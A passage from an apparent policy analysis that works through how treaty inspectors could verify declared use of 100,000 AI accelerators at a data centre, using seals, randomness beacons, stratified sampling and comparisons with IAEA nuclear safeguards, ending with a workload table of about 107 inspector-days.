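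Cankaya would count missing data as an outright failure, but honest operators lose files too. If an operator lost one hourly record in 100,000, a monthly sample of 6,900 records would have about a 7 per cent chance of including a lost one, and the chance over a year would be 56 per cent (own arithmetic). Operators would therefore need to keep spare copies.

Even proof that the operator falsified a record does not show how much forbidden work took place. If one of 230 sampled hours is false, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of false hours in the month is 0.011 to 2.4 per cent, or about 8,000 to 1.7 million accelerator-hours. At full speed, that is enough time for between 9 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic). The smaller figure is below most proposed limits on training, and the larger one is above the level at which several proposals would require a licence.

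If an accelerator's record for one hour proves false, inspectors could re-compute its other hours that month and the same hour on the rest of its rack, since a forbidden run probably used many neighbouring accelerators for days. The operator could not alter those records undetected, because the inspectors would already hold their hashes.

In Shavit's scheme, a single snapshot can be enough to establish how large a training run was. The shard comes with a transcript of the whole run, so if the transcript is authentic, inspectors can learn from it how much computation the run used and on what data. If the operator cannot supply an authentic transcript, inspectors will not know the size of the run. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do.

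## What would a full inspection of 100,000 accelerators involve?

Suppose that inspectors visit the imaginary facility once a year and want a 90 per cent chance of catching 1,000 defects, roughly the number of accelerators needed for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP. The operator declares 60,000 accelerators for training models, 30,000 for answering queries and 10,008 for its researchers' experiments. It first commits to this list, then stops moving hardware. The two sides then draw the sample, and the inspectors check the chosen accelerators and evaluate the results. If the sample were drawn earlier, the operator could correct the list or swap trays in the places the inspectors were about to check.

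### Fixing the list

The operator hands over a list with each accelerator's position, model, serial number, firmware and use. Other parties to a treaty might want proof that the sample came from this list, but the operator may not want to show them the list. NoCherry, a scheme that Karamuk and colleagues designed for audits of private datasets, could provide this proof. The operator would compute a hash of each entry, mixing in a secret random number so that nobody could find the entry by trying likely serial numbers. It would then sign the list of hashes and send it to several independent servers, which would each return a signed receipt showing when the list arrived. The hashes for the whole facility would take up about 6.7 megabytes (own arithmetic).

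The scheme protects data better than it would protect hardware. If a file is altered, it no longer matches its hash. A hash of an inventory entry reveals changes only to the entry, so the operator can still replace a dummy with a genuine accelerator.

### Stopping the hardware

Inspectors therefore seal every rack, so nobody can pull out a tray without breaking a seal. If sealing a rack takes two minutes (a guess) and checking it for empty slots takes one more, the 1,389 racks take 69 person-hours, which a team of ten can finish in a day. The racks keep computing during this work. Before the draw, the inspectors also collect a signed electronic report from every accelerator.

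That is a lot of seals by nuclear standards. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to a video it showed at its safeguards symposium, summarised in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). One AI facility would need about 6 per cent as many.

The seals matter most between the draw and the check, when the operator knows which accelerators the inspectors want and may have days to replace the defective ones. A seal shows whether anyone has opened the rack since the draw, and inspectors should count a broken one as a mismatch even if the accelerator behind it looks right. Cameras show who was in the aisle and what they carried, which helps inspectors tell whether a technician broke the seal by accident or to swap an accelerator. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include tamper-proof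 cameras.

Accelerators keep failing during an inspection. At the rate of ten trays a day estimated earlier, technicians would have to replace about 50 trays during a five-day inspection. They could remove the broken trays in front of an inspector and leave them in a sealed room until the visit ends, so that inspectors can still find any accelerator selected for the sample.

Seals can also keep an inspection result valid after the visit, which the IAEA calls maintaining continuity of knowledge. If technicians open racks at random to replace ten trays a day, about 80 per cent of the seals are still intact after a month, but only about 7 per cent after a year (own arithmetic). A clean hardware check in January would still cover most of the building in February, though seals cannot show whether the firmware has changed. Once inspectors lose continuity, they have to start again. The IAEA (2026)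 reported in June that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared nuclear material at the Iranian facilities attacked a year earlier, because its inspectors had had no access since. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said he hoped to return soon, and that the first goal would be to check whether the seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

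### Drawing the sample

An operator who chose the sample would avoid the defects. Inspectors could also abuse the choice, for example by asking for the accelerators that hold an unreleased model, or by avoiding defects in return for a bribe. Both sides therefore need a draw that neither can influence or predict.

The operator and inspectors can choose accelerators at random without outside help. Suppose the operator secretly picks the number 61,204 and the inspectors pick 88,930. Each side gives the other a hash of its number before either reveals the number itself. The sum is 150,134, and subtracting 100,008 leaves 50,126, so the first accelerator to check is number 50,126 on the list. If either number is random, the result is random too, whatever the other side chose. In practice both numbers would be much longer, and a computer would work out all 230 positions from the sum.

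The weakness is that whoever reveals last learns the result before the other side does. An operator that disliked the result could claim its computer had crashed and ask for a new draw. NoCherry avoids this with a public *randomness beacon*, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random value every three seconds. Nobody can predict the next value unless a set number of the computers collude, and anybody can check each value afterwards. Since the values appear on a fixed schedule, neither the operator nor the inspectors can hold one back.

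In NoCherry, the beacon value that determines the sample is published two rounds, or only seconds, after the operator signs its list. That is too soon for hardware, so the two sides could instead agree on a round several hours later, when the last seal is in place. They could also agree on three rounds, one for each morning of checking, so that the operator never has more than a day's notice of any check. A state that distrusted the beacon could ask to add numbers from both sides to the beacon's output.

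Karamuk and colleagues offer two ways of turning the random value into a sample. In *batch mode*, a computer shuffles the list and takes a fixed number of items. In *per-item mode*, it calculates a number for each item from the random value and the list, and selects the item if that number falls below a threshold. Each item has its own small chance of selection, so the sample size varies. At the imaginary facility, a chance of 0.23 per cent per accelerator would produce 230 checks on average, but anything from 200 to 260 would be normal (own arithmetic).

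Batch mode suits the visit because inspectors need to know how many trays they will open, while per-item mode suits a growing list such as the repair log. Each of the 14,600 accelerators the operator replaces in a year could have a 0.23 per cent chance of being selected as soon as its entry arrives. Inspectors would then trace about 34 a year and have the 90 per cent chance, calculated earlier, of finding at least one of 1,000 fake repairs.

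The two modes detect defects about equally well when defects are rare. For 1,000 items and a sample of 100, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that batch mode has a 41 per cent chance of selecting at least one of five defective items and a 65 per cent chance of selecting at least one of ten. The figures are almost the same for 10,000 items and a sample of 1,000. At the imaginary facility, both modes have about a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 defective items.

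An operator could still cheat by registering many versions of its list, each in a different order, and showing the inspectors only the version whose draw missed every defect. In the example with ten bad items, five hidden attempts raise the chance of escape from 35 to 88 per cent. At the imaginary facility, where a single draw misses 1,000 defects 10 per cent of the time, 22 versions would raise it to 90 per cent (own arithmetic). To prevent this, NoCherry's servers accept only one list under each agreed name, such as the facility and the year, and auditors check afterwards which list the servers hold. This works as long as at least one of the servers the auditors rely on is honest. If the operator registered a list and then abandoned it, the audit fails. In a treaty inspection, the inspectors could accept a single list in person on the first day.

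Karamuk and colleagues have so far tested the scheme only with servers on a local network. The scheme also proves nothing about accelerators the operator left off the list, so inspectors still have to count racks and sample positions from the floor.

### Dividing the sample among strata

The inspectors want the same 90 per cent chance of finding a defect whichever stratum the defects are in, so they check the same fraction of each: 138 of the 60,000 accelerators used for training, 69 of the 30,000 that answer queries and 23 of the 10,008 used by researchers, or 230 in all.

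If f is the fraction that inspectors check, they miss all r defects in a stratum with probability of about (1 − f)^r. The chance of missing the defects in all three strata is the product:

(1 − f)^r₁ × (1 − f)^r₂ × (1 − f)^r₃ = (1 − f)^(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)

The chance of missing every defect depends only on how many there are, as in the earlier example with two equal strata. With f at 0.23 per cent, if there are 1,000 defects, the inspectors miss all of them 10 per cent of the time. If the inspectors had divided the sample equally among the strata, with 77 checks among the training accelerators, they would have caught an operator who put all 1,000 defects there only 72 per cent of the time (own arithmetic).

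The calculation assumes that checking a defective accelerator always reveals the defect. If the researchers used an older model on which the laboratory recognised tampering only half the time, an operator who put all 1,000 defects in their stratum would face a 69 per cent chance of detection. Doubling the checks in that stratum from 23 to 46 would bring the chance back to 90 per cent (own arithmetic).

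Doubling works here because the laboratory's success rate is fixed. When inspectors measure items, their success rate depends on how much the diverter takes from each one, and the diverter can adjust that amount separately in every stratum. In the enrichment plant that Bevill and colleagues describe, for example, the diverter did best by combining one cylinder of enriched uranium with some depleted uranium. The plant also has 600 cylinders of natural uranium, of which inspectors measure 64.

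If the diverter takes everything from natural uranium, the chance of detection is 13.2 per cent. If everything comes from one of the other two strata, it is at least 15.5 per cent. An enriched cylinder holds 60 kilograms of uranium-235, so taking the whole significant quantity of 75 kilograms from that stratum means falsifying at least two cylinders. But the diverter could take 59.8 kilograms from a single enriched cylinder and make up the remaining fifth with 4,040 kilograms of depleted uranium. The chance of detection would then be 8.8 per cent in the enriched stratum and 2.6 per cent in the depleted stratum, or 11.2 per cent overall. Extra measurements of natural uranium would not raise that figure, even though natural uranium has the lowest chance of detection when everything comes from one stratum.

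The loss can be much smaller. Krieger and colleagues studied a pond with two classes of spent fuel and a plan with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion from either class alone. If the diverter took 2 kilograms of plutonium from one class and 6 from the other, the chance fell to 88.1 per cent. Fourteen more checks restored the 90 per cent chance for every split into whole kilograms, although a split of 4.5 and 3.5 kilograms still gave slightly less. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) describes how inspectors can also calculate sample sizes for measurements so that the chance of detection depends only on the total falsified. The method uses deliberately cautious approximations of that chance.

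In an AI facility, inspectors would have to search for the worst split of a diversion across strata whenever they rely on measurements, for example of energy. Bevill and colleagues divided the possible diversion from each stratum into 100 steps and tried all 810,000 useful combinations in 15 seconds. A faster method combines two strata at a time and discards every split that is worse for the diverter than another. It found the same answer in under 0.3 seconds, after 25 seconds of preparation. Both methods slightly overstate the chance of detection because they skip the amounts between steps. Inspectors could run the search on a laptop after receiving the list and adjust the sample before the draw.

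### Checking and evaluating

At each rack, an inspector checks the seal and a technician pulls out the tray. The inspector compares the serial number with the list and confirms that the accelerator has stopped replying over the network. The accelerator then goes to a laboratory, where specialists compare its firmware with its earlier electronic report and look for tampering.

Inspectors count an accelerator selected in the draw as a defect if the operator cannot produce it. Karamuk and colleagues treat missing data the same way, as do the audit standards they cite. The operator may explain a mismatch with repair records that inspectors can verify, but the facility fails if even one mismatch lacks such an explanation.

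### How long it would take

The estimate below assumes eight-hour days, two inspectors per tray, and the half hour per tray guessed earlier. For the laboratory, it uses Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, or about two hours per accelerator. Shavit meant that rate to cover the whole inspection, so the estimate is probably too high.

Opening 230 trays takes 29 inspector-days, and the laboratory work takes 58. Sealing, the electronic census, tracing repairs, preparation and evaluation add about 21, bringing the total to 107 (own arithmetic). Ten inspectors could do everything except the laboratory work in one working week. The total is below the maximum of 140 inspector-days implied by the IAEA figures Baker quotes for a stock check at a large nuclear facility.

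It is far above the IAEA's average of fewer than five days per verification activity, though. According to NEI Magazine, the agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities.

The closest nuclear counterpart is the spent-fuel pond in the earlier example by Krieger and colleagues, where a 90 per cent chance of detection takes 1,094 checks and 53 hours. Inspectors check 44 per cent of the fuel assemblies in the pond and 0.23 per cent of the accelerators in the data centre, because a diverter needs only a few fuel assemblies but about 1,000 accelerators. The data-centre checks still take 115 hours, with two inspectors at each check, because opening a tray takes much longer than photographing a fuel assembly. For a 50 per cent chance of detection, the pond checks take 17 hours and the data-centre checks take 35.

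Lowering the detection probability to 50 per cent would cut the total at the data centre from 107 to 47 inspector-days. Whether that would still deter cheating depends on the penalty. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that an operator who weighs only average gains and losses has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and R is the loss from being caught. The loss therefore has to be at least a ninth of the gain at 90 per cent detection, equal to the gain at 50 per cent, and four times the gain at 20 per cent. Nobody can reliably estimate how much a state would gain from a forbidden model.

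The inspection workload rises quickly as the limit on training compute falls. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOP, inspectors need to make 2,149 checks, which would take about 830 inspector-days, six times as many as the largest nuclear stock check.

The operator's losses depend mainly on how it schedules the openings. If each opening stops only the rack's 72 accelerators for half an hour, the total loss is 8,280 accelerator-hours, equivalent to stopping the whole building for five minutes. But if the 60,000 training accelerators all work on one model and wait whenever one of their racks stops, 138 separate openings in those racks waste as much computing time as stopping the building for 41 hours. The operator would lose less by pausing the training run once, for 14 hours, while five teams open all 138 trays. That is equivalent to stopping the whole building for about eight hours, or 0.1 per cent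 of its yearly capacity. Baker's assumption that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day gives five and a half hours (own arithmetic).

If technicians have to send whole trays to the laboratory, 920 accelerators would be away, perhaps for two weeks. The facility could replace them in the meantime from its spares, which number at least 5,000 by the earlier estimate.

### Could one inspectorate cover the world?

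Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to take 232,000 chip samples a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100.

The required sample grows in proportion to the world's total computing power. With the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, all at Shavit's assumed speed, inspectors would need to sample about 468,000 chips a year. If every chip were as fast as an H100, about 156,000 would be enough, because a violator would need more of the slower chips for the same run (own arithmetic). The world's stock contains several generations of chips, so the required sample may well lie between these two figures.

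Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector looks optimistic compared with the IAEA's record. If the agency still had about 280 inspectors in 2023, each spent about 50 days in the field. Checking 1,000 chips in that time means checking 20 a day, which would take ten hours of opening trays each day even for someone working alone. Shavit thought the rate especially plausible if inspectors examined the chips at a central location. If they instead worked as at the imaginary facility, 468,000 samples would take 58,500 days in the field, four times the IAEA's total. At 50 days each, that would require about 1,170 field inspectors. With 470 laboratory staff, the total would be nearly six times the IAEA's 280 inspectors, without counting travel or sealing.

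Under the same assumptions, runs of 10^26 FLOP would require 46,000 samples and about 160 people. An inspectorate smaller than the IAEA could therefore cover the largest runs, but probably not runs of 10^25 FLOP unless most chips were brought to it.

Recruiting these inspectors may be harder than paying for them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. At the inspectors' pay, a staff of 160 would cost $13 million to $21 million a year. At $500,000 each, they would cost $80 million. Both sums are small compared with the cost of the hardware, but an inspectorate that paid IAEA salaries would probably lose its best staff to the companies it inspects.

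A worldwide sample also needs a worldwide list of chips. Epoch AI, whose count Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner, so inspectors who drew one of those would not know where to find it.

### The whole plan

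The table sets out a yearly inspection of the imaginary facility with a 90 per cent chance of catching 1,000 defects (own arithmetic). It assumes that the laboratory recognises every defect. The check on workloads runs all year, and the table omits staff time for it because machines do most of the work.

| Step | What happens | Number | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | The operator hands over its list, and inspectors search it for repeated serial numbers | 100,008 entries | 2 |
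| Freeze | Inspectors seal the racks, look for empty slots and set up cameras | 1,389 racks | 8.7 |
| Census | Every accelerator sends a signed report of its identity and firmware | 100,008 reports | 1 |
| Draw | A beacon value agreed in advance selects 138 + 69 + 23 accelerators | 230 accelerators | under 0.1 |
| Match | Inspectors check the seal, open the tray and compare the serial number | 230 accelerators | 28.8 |
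| Examine | The laboratory checks firmware and looks for tampering | 230 accelerators | 57.5 |
| Trace repairs | Inspectors follow randomly chosen replacements back to the supplier | about 34 a year | 4.3 |
| Re-compute | Trusted machines repeat randomly chosen hours of declared work | 230 accelerator-hours a month | not counted |
| Evaluate | Inspectors investigate every mismatch, and one without a verified explanation fails the facility | all mismatches | 5 |
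| Total | | | about 107 |
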